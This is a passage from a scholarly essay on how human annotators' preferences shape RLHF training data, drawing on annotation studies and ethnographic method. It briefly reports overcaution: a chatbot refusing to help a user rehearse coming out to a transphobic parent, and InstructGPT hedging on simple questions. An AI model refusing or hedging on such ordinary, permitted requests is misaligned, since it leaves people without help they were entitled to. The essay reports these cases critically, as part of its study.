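Inattention may explain some of the inconsistencies, but probably not all of them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the problem persists among annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. The PluriHarms results support this, since the same group that diverged on the reactor prompts was consistent on Goldman Sachs. In PRISM, however, the unmoved sliders and the score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the question look like inattention.

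Developers could find out more at little cost by repeating some items. The team estimates that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would add $250.

### What repeated questions cannot detect

An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answers next week and pass every consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that their tests cannot detect this kind of failure.

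Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two chatbot answers were. Their ratings were stable when they saw the same pair again after a delay and in the opposite order. But they agreed with one another much less about similarity of meaning than about similarity of form. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form. Each annotator may have had a settled but different idea of what makes two texts mean the same thing, or they may have shared the idea and applied stricter or looser standards.

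Statistical tests can show that a question works differently in different groups if researchers have several questions about the same value and know which group each person belongs to. Researchers still have to ask people how they understood the question. For the most thorough checks, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they read the criteria and reached their judgments.

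### What the free text added

PRISM partly substitutes for such interviews, because its participants also wrote about what they wanted from AI. In the same survey, they used sliders to rate how important various qualities were. Kirk and colleagues report average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100 for factuality, fluency and helpfulness, which looks like a consensus.

The open answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed come from this survey. They show that the factuality score is a poor guide to what people mean by truthfulness. Most of the 49% who asked for truthfulness used only a word such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who said more, some asked for sources, expert opinion or unpopular views. Others wanted to hear all sides and judge for themselves, and a smaller group trusted processes such as peer review.

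A model that cites the expert consensus will satisfy some of these people and look biased to others. One participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the accurate answers as propaganda. If the participant gave those answers a low score, researchers could not tell from the score alone that the participant disputed what counted as true.

The written answers also help to explain middling average ratings, because participants often wanted opposite things. Participants rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at 54 on average, with a wide spread. Of the 15% who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. One asked for "false compassion", while another found the idea "very creepy".

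Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them. Others had mixed views, and many wanted to be able to override a restriction after a warning. One person described a chatbot refusing to help rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals lowered an answer's score, but a score doesn't show whether someone opposes all restrictions or wanted an exception in this case.

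But people's written preferences do not reliably predict their choices. Kirk and colleagues found that the qualities participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the ones they credited for their choices in conversation. In a talk, *Putting the H Back in RLHF*, Kirk said that people's choices often conflict with their stated preferences about AI's social abilities.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims. Nine of those answers contained at least one error, and two participants had picked the answer with the most mistakes. These two participants may well have valued truth but not known the facts. If so, their written wishes would be a better guide to their values than their choices.

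In their written answers, people mentioned what came to mind in a few sentences and probably left out what they took for granted. In Africa, PRISM recruited only in South Africa, and only in English. None of the 1,500 answers asked for an AI that cares about returning favours, though returning a favour may be the main reason for the woman in Kenya to help her brother.

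## How feedback work is organised and instructed

An annotator who compares two replies to the woman in Kenya works for a client, who decides who may do the job, writes down what a good reply looks like and discards some of the results. Two papers describe these steps in detail. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI made InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic project that preceded Claude.

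### One judgment under OpenAI's rules

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators. Candidates flagged sensitive texts and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. They mostly picked people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Someone from western Kenya who often disagreed with the researchers about family matters would have been less likely to be hired.

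The successful candidates received written guidelines, and OpenAI published excerpts from the version for its final evaluations. Under these guidelines, a helpful answer follows the user's intention and does not assume facts the user has not supplied. A harmless answer avoids bad real-world advice. In borderline cases, annotators should ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

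These rules already favour some replies to the woman. Reply B, which tells her to send part of the money, is marked down if it assumes her brother is in need. If a reply says a good sister would help, the annotator should tick a box marked "Expresses moral judgment", which is listed with boxes for violent content and harmful advice. The customer-assistant test also turns a question about family duty into one about good service.

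The annotator scores each answer from 1 to 7, ticks any boxes that apply and ranks the answers. Researchers answer questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Usually only one annotator judges each set of answers, because a second opinion costs money. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of developers' documentation, Chalkidis (2025) notes that OpenAI then split the rankings into pairs and dropped the ties. The company reported no special use of the ticked boxes in training.

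The priorities also changed during the project. Annotators put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If the woman asked for a message offering her brother everything she had, an annotator producing training data would probably favour a reply that simply wrote it. In the final evaluations, the same annotator might favour one that warned her first.

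Annotators marked only 1.1% of the training prompts for OpenAI's reward model as requests for a moral judgment. Most users wanted help with ordinary tasks such as writing, brainstorming or finding information.

### Anthropic's looser instructions

Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They began with US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. From these they chose those who wrote the most varied and sophisticated conversations, and they later added people from Upwork. They did not select workers for agreement with the researchers' own choices.

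Annotators still had less freedom than this suggests. The detailed instructions used the example of someone introducing a new dog to a cat. They praised accurate, modest advice and criticised a friendly reply for asking for unnecessary details about the pets. An annotator who followed this example might mark down a reply that asked the woman why her brother needed money, although the instructions allowed relevant questions. The researchers also discussed difficult cases with their regular annotators on Slack.

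The way annotators were paid affected who supplied most of the data. Upwork annotators could earn an hourly rate, whereas Mechanical Turk paid by task, which encouraged quicker conversations. Mechanical Turk workers made up about half of the regular team but usually supplied 80–85% of its comparisons. Anthropic aimed to pay well above California's minimum wage and raised its rates when slower models made tasks take longer.

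Close calls were often left out of the data. Annotators were instructed to choose a button near the middle when two replies were equally good, and the researchers discarded every comparison with the weakest preference. If annotators were nearly indifferent between telling the woman to keep her money and telling her to send some, many of their judgments would not have been used to train the reward model.

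Both companies surveyed their annotators.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 19 of about 40 | 28 regular and 115 occasional annotators |
| Ethnicity | 53% Southeast Asian, 32% white | 68% white (regular), 82% white (occasional) |
| Under 35 | 75% | 46% (regular), 25% (occasional) |
| Agreement on answers | About 73% between annotators | About 63% between annotators and researchers |

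OpenAI's sample was very small, with Filipinos and Bangladeshis each making up 22% of respondents, or about four people. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) gives their combined share as 50% of all annotators, but the survey supports only 44%, and only for those who replied. Demographic categories also reveal little about experiences that might matter here, such as having had to refuse a relative.

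In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) looked for values in the resulting data. They coded 6,501 examples from Anthropic's dataset and assigned 37% to "information seeking", 31% to "wisdom/knowledge" and only 3% to justice and rights. They analysed both chosen and rejected answers, so these shares probably reflect what people asked about more than why annotators preferred one answer to another.

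### The case for guidelines

Developers have good reasons to instruct annotators. Annotators can interpret "helpful" differently, so a written definition makes their choices comparable. They also miss problems. Anthropic's annotators often preferred answers with broken web links, even though Anthropic had warned them in the instructions that the model invented links. Developers also need some uniformity for safety, since a company cannot leave each annotator to decide whether its chatbot should help someone commit a crime.

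A flawed guideline affects every annotator who follows it. OpenAI told its annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions.

Quality checks can also discourage difficult work. Researchers often test annotators against "gold" labels, which are the researchers' own answers to a sample of tasks. Anthropic found this hard to apply to open-ended conversations and tried having annotators review each other's choices instead. Annotators who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. If the company had paid or dismissed people based on those scores, they would have had a reason to avoid questions like the woman's.

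Guidance may also reach annotators through an intermediary. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), researchers sent feedback for 40 external annotators to an intermediary, who chose how to pass it on. The annotators worked on answers based on retrieved documents, not on questions of value, but a developer that outsources comparisons could also lack control over how its guidance is passed on.

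### Three roles for an annotator

Whether disagreement with the developer counts as a mistake depends on the annotator's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider, in which case the developer can freely overrule them. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority to decide how the system should behave because they represent the public.

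| Role | A question about the woman's case | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which reply fits company policy? | People who judge as the developer would | As error |
| Evidence about facts | Does the reply describe the transfer fees correctly? | People with relevant knowledge | Usually as error |
| Evidence about a community | Would people in her county expect her to send money? | A representative sample, or people who know local opinion well | As part of the finding |
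| Authority | Should the chatbot take sides in family disputes? | A random, representative group | As a dispute to settle by a fair procedure |

The right response to a 60/40 split therefore depends on the annotators' role. If they are standing in for the developer, the 40% may need retraining. If their answers are evidence of what people in the woman's county think, the split is a result to report, and filtering out the minority would falsify it.

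Coyne classes OpenAI's project as extension, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He classes Anthropic's as evidence but objects that the Slack discussions diluted the annotators' independent judgment. The example of the dog and the cat suggests that the written instructions also diluted it. Vague instructions, by contrast, leave annotators unable to tell whether to follow company policy, local opinion or their own conscience. Coyne suggests this may help explain why they so often disagree.

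He also warns that a company could present its own decisions as those of experts or the public and so appear less responsible for any harm. Extension at least leaves responsibility with the developer. Authority is harder to establish, because a lone annotator has none and even a representative group has it only if the company agrees to be bound by the group's decisions. For the woman's question, someone would also have to decide whether the relevant public was her county, Kenya or everyone who uses the chatbot.

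Coyne recommends using different roles for different aspects of an answer. The developer could decide on tone, knowledgeable annotators could check a medicine's dosage, and a representative group could decide whether the chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. The woman's question might require all three kinds of judgment. Coyne leaves open how to weigh the results when they conflict.

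### Judgments and the situations behind them

Even if the group were representative, the data would not include the woman's circumstances. Arzberger and colleagues argue that values are "situated", meaning that what a value requires depends on the person, the setting and the moment. They draw on feminist epistemology, which studies how people's social positions affect what they know. They say values vary in three ways, all of which the woman's case illustrates. People may disagree about what counts as generosity. They may agree on that but disagree about how to practise it, for instance whether to send cash or pay a school directly. Or they may differ in how they rank generosity against providing for their own children.

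Arzberger and colleagues' main example is an annotator who asks a chatbot for advice about stress. One reply offers practical steps and the other offers sympathy. The annotator is under acute stress at the time and chooses sympathy, but the task records neither the stress nor the reason for the choice. A reward model trained on this choice could learn to favour sympathy whenever someone asks about stress, including for people who want practical help. Arzberger and colleagues say the system will treat the choice as a preference for sympathy in all situations, which is too strong because a reward model scores each answer together with its prompt.

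They propose collecting people's reasons and circumstances along with their choices, first from annotators and later from users. They admit that a situation can have an almost unlimited number of factors, and that the interview techniques best suited to drawing out values are hard to scale or turn into data. They answer the worry that every case would need separate treatment by pointing out that people in similar situations often have much in common. Their argument is conceptual and they did no fieldwork, so they do not show how much recording these details would improve a model.

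### What fieldworkers saw

In *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada studied annotation work between 2019 and 2021 through observation, 55 interviews and 210 instruction documents. In Venezuela, they signed up to three online platforms, did tasks themselves and interviewed 33 workers by video. In Buenos Aires, they followed projects at an outsourcing firm that recruits from poor and marginalised groups. They shadowed workers, interviewed ten of them and sat in on briefings and meetings with clients.

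The instruction documents included threats of bans and non-payment and prompted workers to think about what the client wanted. Workers who had trouble with the language of the instructions used Google Translate and wrote guides in Spanish for one another. None of this is visible in a finished dataset. If ten annotators consult the same guide, their answers will tend to match, and a developer checking for agreement could mistake the matching answers for independent judgments.

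Much of the work involved labelling images or moderating content, so the study does not show how people compare chatbot answers. Miceli and Posada also recruited many of the platform workers through other participants, so the sample may overrepresent people who shared contacts and advice.

*The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) drew on questionnaires and interviews with 220 data workers in Argentina, 477 in Brazil and 214 in Venezuela. They were highly educated, but economic hardship and insecure work were widespread. People who depend on this income have a strong reason to give the answer they think the client wants.

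More recent fieldwork took place where people learn the job. For *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), researchers spent eight months between May 2024 and August 2025 at seven sites in Dhaka and Jashore, Bangladesh, working mainly with computer training centres. They combined observation with interviews and biographies of people who did platform work such as annotation and content moderation.

Working conditions may also change what annotators prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress could push many annotators' choices in the same direction. Suppose 60% of rested annotators would tell the woman to keep her money, but only 40% of exhausted ones would. If exhausted annotators make 30% of the judgments, the overall share falls to 54%, and the gap between the two replies' scores shrinks from 0.41 to 0.16. Removing inconsistent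 annotators, as Ghafouri and colleagues tried, would not help if everyone's preferences had shifted in the same way.

So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less from preference comparisons. Strain could carry over if the same people do both kinds of work.

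In an anonymous survey by OpenAI, the 19 annotators who responded generally enjoyed the work and considered the pay fair, though some found the tasks repetitive. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes an open dataset of human comparisons. It names the dataset's two suppliers, Scale AI and Translated, and lists protections for annotators such as an anonymous hotline and a way to appeal bad ratings. These accounts come from the client or describe its suppliers' policies, but an observer could check whether annotators feel able to use the hotline.

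### Where human comparisons still enter

Developers have disclosed much less about annotators since 2022. Chalkidis examined documents for six model families from five companies, covering releases up to August 2025. He found no further information on how OpenAI recruited or prepared annotators for GPT-4 and later models. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention outside platforms whose workers choose between outputs, evaluate them against set criteria and try to provoke unsafe behaviour. He found no figures for how many human comparisons either company collected for these models.

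AI systems now do much of this comparing. Coyne cites early studies in which AI feedback matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks, and it costs far less. Some tasks need no comparisons because a program can check the answer. According to Chalkidis, the French developer Mistral limited the alignment of its Magistral model to problems with verifiable solutions. No program can check whether the woman should help her brother, so a person or a model still has to judge the replies.

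With AI feedback, people may influence that judgment only by writing the principles that a model applies. Coyne regards the choice of principles as an extension of the developer's judgment. To apply them, the model draws on its training text, which may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or both. Someone who writes a principle about respecting family obligations may never consider a case like the woman's, and the model will have to work out what the principle means for her. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a group from outside the company chooses the principles, but a model still applies them.

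Coyne still describes RLHF as the dominant way of aligning language models after their initial training, and the Claude 4 documents show that people were still choosing between outputs in 2025. OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that outsiders do not know exactly how OpenAI turns it into instructions for annotators.

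## Participant observation and the gap between words and conduct

A participant observer living near the woman in western Kenya could see how her relatives react when she avoids her brother's calls, and whether he ever repays what she does send. The method owes much to Bronisław Malinowski, who worked in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, during the First World War. He told anthropologists to live among the people they studied, learn their language and record everyday life as carefully as ceremonies. Pelkmans notes in *Radicalising Anthropological Research* that students still read Malinowski's account of the method.

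### How fieldwork proceeds

A researcher first needs someone to vouch for them, and that person's standing affects who will talk and what they will say. *Talk Is Cheap* (Jerolmack and Khan, 2014) describes the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh's research in a public housing project, where much of what he first heard and saw was staged for him. Over time, gang members and community organisers came to see his research as a hustle much like their own. They gave him information, which he later checked, in exchange for services. They also let him attend their negotiations with each other and the police, where they had too much at stake to perform for him.

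A long stay also lets the researcher see rare events, such as a funeral or a failed harvest, and see how a request for money turns out months later. Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, point out that even a year is often too short for this. They cite Renato Rosaldo's 1980 book on the Ilongot of the Philippines, in which he found shifting alliances and new marriage strategies where anthropologists had tended to assume lasting customs.

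Researchers who take part face the same demands as everyone else. In western Kenya, a researcher with a salary would soon receive requests for money. If the researcher refused one clumsily, people would probably explain what a decent person would have done, and the researcher would learn a rule that nobody had thought to mention. The sociologist Matthew Desmond joined a crew of forest firefighters in the United States. The men had grown up in rural, working-class families, hunting, camping and working with their hands. Desmond concluded that the work suited habits they already had, and that thrills and status did not explain why they did it.

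Fieldworkers usually jot down a few words during the day and write full notes that evening, before their memory fades. They try to separate what they saw and heard from what they think it meant. A note on the Kenyan woman might read: "Friday, phone rang twice. She looked at the screen and put it under a cushion. Told her daughter the battery was dead. Sister-in-law present." The fieldworker records who was present because it could later explain the whole episode.

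The researcher then compares situations. Does the woman also hide the phone when her sister calls, or when her sister-in-law is away? Does she answer after the harvest, when everybody knows she has money? Lamont and Swidler object that most ethnographers cannot tell which feature of a situation matters, because they cannot vary one feature at a time. Jakiela and Ozier could do this in their investment experiment, but a fieldworker has to wait for a day when the sister-in-law is away, and other things will probably differ that day too.

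Careful fieldworkers also look for cases that contradict their account. If the notes suggest that the woman avoids all requests, and she then sends money to a cousin within the hour, the researcher has to revise the account. Jerolmack and Khan give the example of a middle-class man from a city on Desmond's crew. He was less competent than the others, and they ostracised him. His case made Desmond more confident that upbringing mattered, but the man's failure is what the theory would predict. A city-raised recruit who did the work well from the start would have been a stronger test.

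In Lamont and Swidler's description, classic ethnography includes a long stay, repeated questioning, a systematic account of local institutions such as kinship and ritual, and enough observation to see how people use those institutions in practice. Because fieldwork combines questioning with observation, the researcher can compare what people say with what they do.

### Values that nobody states

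Lambek and Das, who locate ethics in ordinary action, give the strongest reason to watch people as well as ask them. Lambek argues that ethics is mostly tacit and rests more on shared practice than on rules. Even speaking commits people to standards, because a promise or an apology gives others grounds to hold the speaker to it. Das, who has worked for many years in poor neighbourhoods of Delhi, studies small, repeated acts of care that people would hardly think to report. On this view, the Kenyan woman's dead battery may be a courtesy. It spares her brother an open refusal, so she can go on acting as a generous sister and he as a brother who has not been turned down.

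The sociologist Annette Lareau found unstated values in her study of American families, *Unequal Childhoods* (2003). In interviews, middle-class and working-class mothers expressed similar beliefs about devoting themselves to their children, but when Lareau observed families at home, she saw two different ways of raising a child. Middle-class parents filled their children's time with sports and music lessons, and reasoned and negotiated with them. Working-class parents gave their children more freedom to organise their own time but set firm rules. Parents could not readily describe these patterns because they took them for granted.

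A questionnaire based on the mothers' own statements would have recorded a consensus. Lareau needed fieldwork to discover the difference, but a survey researcher could then have written questions about it, such as who decides what a child does after school, and found out how common each pattern was.

The anthropologist Jarrett Zigon divides moral life differently. He thinks people mostly act on moral dispositions without reflecting on them, and he reserves the word "ethics" for what they do in a "moral breakdown", when something forces them to stop and work out how to act. Their aim is then to get back to a life that does not need such reflection. The Kenyan woman may handle phone calls by habit for years and then face a breakdown on the day her brother appears at her door. Zigon advises fieldworkers to study such moments, since people then have to make their values explicit. Lambek and Das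 would draw the line less sharply, because deciding which calls to miss already takes judgment.

If Zigon is right, annotators doing a comparison task have to reflect on something they might otherwise handle by habit, so even their sincere answers could differ from how they usually act. But someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a brother may already be in what Zigon calls a moral breakdown, and may have thought about little else for days.

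Laidlaw emphasises people's capacity to stand back from their own conduct and change it, which he calls ethical freedom. He did fieldwork among Jains in India, where prosperous lay families revere the ideal of renouncing the world while still running businesses. An observer who saw only the trading would miss how much the ideal matters to them. Similarly, the Kenyan woman might turn off her phone from habit, or because she has resolved to become someone who puts her children first. The two acts look the same, so the researcher has to ask her why she does it.

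### A father who missed Parents' Day

The sociologist Alice Goffman spent six years doing fieldwork with young Black men in a poor neighbourhood of Philadelphia, many of whom had warrants out for their arrest. Jerolmack and Khan use her 2009 article to show how a researcher can check an explanation against conduct. (Critics later disputed parts of her wider account of this fieldwork.)

One of the men, whom Goffman calls Mike, did not go to Parents' Day at his son's school. When his girlfriend got angry, he blamed a warrant and asked how he could be there for his children if he was locked up. An interviewer would have had good reason to believe him. Goffman had seen the police handcuff men at the hospital while their girlfriends were in labour, wait for them at work, and raid the homes of their parents and girlfriends. Mike had spent more than three years in jail between 2002 and 2007, after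 repeated arrests for minor matters such as unpaid court fees.

But Goffman could compare Mike's explanation with what he did at other times. He was out of jail for 139 weeks in those years and was wanted on a warrant for 35 of them. If warrants kept him from a respectable life, he should have behaved differently in the other 104. He and his friend Reggie, who also blamed his wanted status, made no effort to get a job, an apartment or a driving licence even when they were in good standing with the authorities. Mike also went proudly to a parent–teacher conference after paying his son's overdue school fees.

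Goffman concluded that one man had missed Parents' Day because he could not pay the fees and did not want to face the school. He could use the warrant for his arrest as a less embarrassing excuse. She called such explanations half-truths, because the danger of arrest was real and did weaken the men's ties to work and family.

On this interpretation, Mike cared a great deal about being seen as a father who provides, although he never said so. His absence alone could suggest that he did not care about his son's schooling, and his excuse suggests only that he feared arrest. Goffman's reading rests on the missed day, the debt, the excuse and the conference taken together. The inference would be stronger if he had also been wanted on the day of the conference, but Jerolmack and Khan do not mention whether he was. Without that detail, the conference fits his own explanation too. His behaviour over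 jobs and licences is clearer evidence against that explanation, but weaker evidence of what he valued as a father.

### Hotels that said no and employers who said yes

Single cases like Mike's cannot show how often people act differently from what they say. The best-known attempt to measure this gap dates from the early 1930s, when the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. Prejudice against Chinese people was widespread, and LaPiere expected hotels and restaurants to turn the couple away. In 251 visits, only one business refused them. Six months later he wrote to the same businesses to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no and only one gave a clear yes.

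About half of the businesses did not reply, but that cannot explain the result. Even if all 123 of them would have said yes, 47% of the places visited would still have said no, and at most one of those had turned the couple away. A more serious problem is that the letters and the visits tested different things. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the front desk. LaPiere asked about Chinese guests in general, whereas the staff had met two particular people, often with a white professor. Staff may also have found it easier to refuse in writing than face to face.

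Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later writers misread the study as showing a gap between attitudes and behaviour. LaPiere took an attitude to be a tendency to act in a certain way, so the gap he found was between people's true attitudes and what a questionnaire measures. By that definition, serving the couple was evidence of the staff's attitude. It is weaker evidence of their values, since a clerk who disapproved of Chinese guests might have served them to avoid a scene.

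In 2005 the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian published a more careful comparison, which found a gap in the opposite direction. Young men posing as job seekers applied for real jobs in Milwaukee, some with a criminal record on their applications. The researchers also surveyed the employers, asking how likely they would be to hire a hypothetical applicant with a record. Jerolmack and Khan report a 61.7% chance of a positive response to a Black ex-offender in the survey, but a callback rate of 14.7% in the experiment.

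The two percentages measure different things, because the hypothetical applicant had no competitors. An employer might be willing to hire a man with a record and still prefer someone else who applied that week. Pager and Quillian thought an employer could sincerely expect to hire the man in the description and then act differently when a real applicant walked in.

They also reported that employers who said they would hire an ex-offender were no more likely to call one back. This result is the more damaging one for surveys because it suggests that the answers could not even identify the more willing employers. But Brauer, Day and Hammond reanalysed the data in *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?* and found that the study had too little statistical power to detect even a strong link. Their Bayesian analysis, which estimates how plausible links of different sizes are given the data, could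 not rule out a strong link.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that 62 of 100 employers say they would hire the man, 38 say they would not, and 15 of the 100 call him back. If their answers were unrelated to whether they called, about 9 callbacks would come from the willing group and 6 from the unwilling one. If willing employers were twice as likely to call, the expected split would be about 11.5 to 3.5. A difference of two or three calls could easily be due to chance. Brauer and colleagues showed only that these data cannot establish a gap between what employers say and what they do, which leaves open whether there is one.

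### The "attitudinal fallacy" and its critics

Jerolmack and Khan use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for the mistake of inferring what people do in real situations from what they say. They think many interview and survey researchers routinely make this mistake. In their view, opinions and actions both depend on the situation and on who else is present, so lying and poor measurement don't fully explain why the two differ.

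In one older study, factory workers who exaggerated how often they went to union meetings seemed to be reporting how often they ought to go. In another, people in a small Kansas town said drinking was wrong and voted to keep the town officially dry, though many drank moderately at home. Charles Warriner, the sociologist who studied the town, did not call them liars, because he thought the public rule expressed their loyalty to the community and was as real as the private drinking.

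A gap between what people say and what they do does not by itself show that they misstated their values. The workers' answers were a poor record of attendance but good evidence that they thought attendance mattered. An employer who says that a criminal record should not rule a man out, and then ignores his application, may hold the value and fail to act on it. A system trained only on hiring decisions would learn the failure.

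Jerolmack and Khan acknowledge that interviews reveal how people see the world and that survey findings, unlike ethnographic ones, can be generalised to a population. They also accept self-reports as evidence of conduct where researchers have shown that the two match. In studies of voting, for example, the correlation between attitude and behaviour has reached 0.85.

One of the people Jerolmack and Khan criticised was the sociologist Stephen Vaisey, who had defended multiple-choice questions in 2009. He said an interview is like describing a suspect to a sketch artist, while a survey is like picking the suspect out of a line-up. People are bad at describing how they make moral decisions, he argued, but they may recognise the right description when they see it. Vaisey found that when American teenagers chose from several ways of deciding what is right, their choices predicted the behaviour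 they reported three years later. Jerolmack and Khan replied that he had only compared words with words, since the teenagers had reported both their moral outlook and their behaviour in the same survey.

In his 2014 response, Vaisey called the attitudinal fallacy itself a fallacy and argued for using many methods. His defence rests on correlation, because survey answers can be wrong about how much people do something and still show who does it more. Jerolmack and Khan cite research finding that Americans report going to church about twice as often as they do. If everyone doubled their true figure, the survey would overstate attendance but still rank churchgoers correctly.

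This reply works when a survey needs only a ranking, as preference surveys often do, but it fails when groups exaggerate differently. The same research found no such exaggeration among Europeans, so a survey comparing them with Americans would make the Americans look more observant than they are. Lamont and Swidler mention a similar problem in Africa, where women tend to exaggerate their poverty and men their wealth. A researcher comparing what sisters and brothers can afford to give would have to allow for both.

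The dispute is partly about where to look for culture. Jerolmack and Khan complain that sociologists who study culture and cognition look for culture in individual minds, in the frames and schemas that people use to interpret events, and neglect how people work out meanings together. Cerulo, who works in that field, offers three suggestions in *Reassessing the Problem* (2014) that are meant to moderate their critique rather than reject it.

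Lamont and Swidler think that asking whether attitudes match behaviour is too narrow a test. They use interviews to learn how people classify others, what they imagine for themselves and what lets them feel that they are good and worthwhile. Much of this never becomes visible in conduct. They add that an observer sees only the immediate situation and can miss the larger one, including obligations to kin. A fieldworker who watched the Kenyan woman ignore a call would not learn that her brother had once paid her children's school fees unless somebody mentioned it. In *Interviews and Inference*, Tavory (2020) summarises another reply, that talk is itself a kind of action. When the woman tells her brother that she lost her phone, her words are part of how she treats him.

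Small and Cook (2021), in *Using Interviews to Understand Why*, make the most useful distinction. They point out that "what people say" and "what they do" can refer to several different gaps:

- between what the woman says she believes about helping a brother and what she really believes
- between what she says she gave last year and what she gave
- between what she says she would do if he asked again and what she would do
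- between the reason she gives for refusing and the reason she refused

The studies by LaPiere and by Pager and Quillian concern the third gap, and the church figures concern the second. None of these directly addresses the first gap, which matters most to anyone trying to learn her values. Goffman's study of Mike addresses the fourth.

Small and Cook also describe conduct that observers cannot interpret just by watching. Someone who decides not to offer a loan does nothing a fieldworker could record. People who live under another person's power, such as employees or abused spouses, may deliberately act against their own views. If the Kenyan woman's husband controlled the household's money, the transfers she made in front of him might reveal more about his wishes than hers.

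### Conversation logs

Chatbot companies' logs of user conversations are another record of conduct. Reading them is a kind of observation without participation, on a scale no fieldworker could match. Unlike annotators, the users bring their own problems to these conversations.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of such logs, began with 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. A Claude model picked out the 308,210 (44%) in which the answer depended on judgment more than on facts. Another then labeled the values it found in these, using one to four words for each. The study was mainly about Claude's values, but it also produced 2,483 different labels for users' values.

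The two lists are not comparable because the team counted values that Claude stated or merely showed in its answers, but only values that users stated explicitly, to protect users' privacy. If someone planning a family reunion wrote that they wanted it to strengthen family bonds, the model would record "family bonds". If they also worried about the price of a resort, it would not infer that they wanted poorer relatives to be able to come. Under this rule, the model found user values in 45.1% of the conversations. A separate classification, which also allowed for values that users "strongly" implied, found some in 64.3%.

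| User value | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.8% |
| Efficiency | 2.6% |
| Clarity | 2.2% |
| Professionalism | 1.5% |
| Directness | 1.5% |

These labels can be misleading. "Authenticity" came up most often when people wanted help with marketing, fiction or job applications, and many of them may have wanted text that did not sound artificial rather than a moral ideal. Claude was especially likely both to support and to resist "creative freedom". Huang and colleagues suggest that some users meant a more fulfilling career and others meant violent content.

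Reviewers checked the method on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They compared each list of a user's values with the values they would have named themselves, and judged the lists acceptable in 93.8% of cases. The team did not measure how often reviewers agreed with one another, so the figure does not show that two people reading the same conversation would find the same values.

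The logs are better at showing when values come up. In relationship advice, Claude was unusually likely to express "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect". Claude also stated its values more openly when it resisted or reframed what a user wanted. Huang and colleagues connect this with the psychologist Milton Rokeach's view that values are most apparent under challenge, which is close to Zigon's reason for studying breakdowns. Their data do not show whether users also become more explicit about their values when Claude resists them, or who raised a value first. A user who mentions "boundaries" could therefore be repeating Claude's word.

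Suppose the woman asked Claude about her savings and wrote that family should help each other. The study might record "family support" on her side and "healthy boundaries" on Claude's. It would miss that she had already hidden her phone twice that week, because she would have no reason to mention it. The privacy rules also kept people from reading the conversations, excluded anything that appeared in only one or a few of them, and limited the results to group totals. Researchers therefore could not follow her from one month to the next, and the results might omit values that few users expressed.

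The log would also end before she decided what to do. Anthropic could ask consenting users what they did after getting advice, and some would answer accurately. Others would probably report what they thought they should have done, as the factory workers did when asked about union meetings.

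## Thick description and the meaning of an act

A fieldworker who sees the woman in western Kenya push a ringing phone under a cushion may not know what she is doing. She could be dodging a request, sparing her brother an open refusal or keeping the noise from a sleeping baby. Gilbert Ryle, from whom Clifford Geertz took the term "thick description", explored this kind of uncertainty in two essays on thinking.

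### Winks and twitches

Ryle imagined two boys who each contract an eyelid, one because of a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. In *Thick Description*, Geertz explains that the second movement is a wink because the boy makes it deliberately, to send a particular message to a particular person, using an established code, and without the others present knowing. In that setting, moving his eyelid on purpose is winking, so he does one thing rather than two. Ryle added a third boy who mimics the wink and a fourth who parodies the third, though all four movements would look much the same on film.

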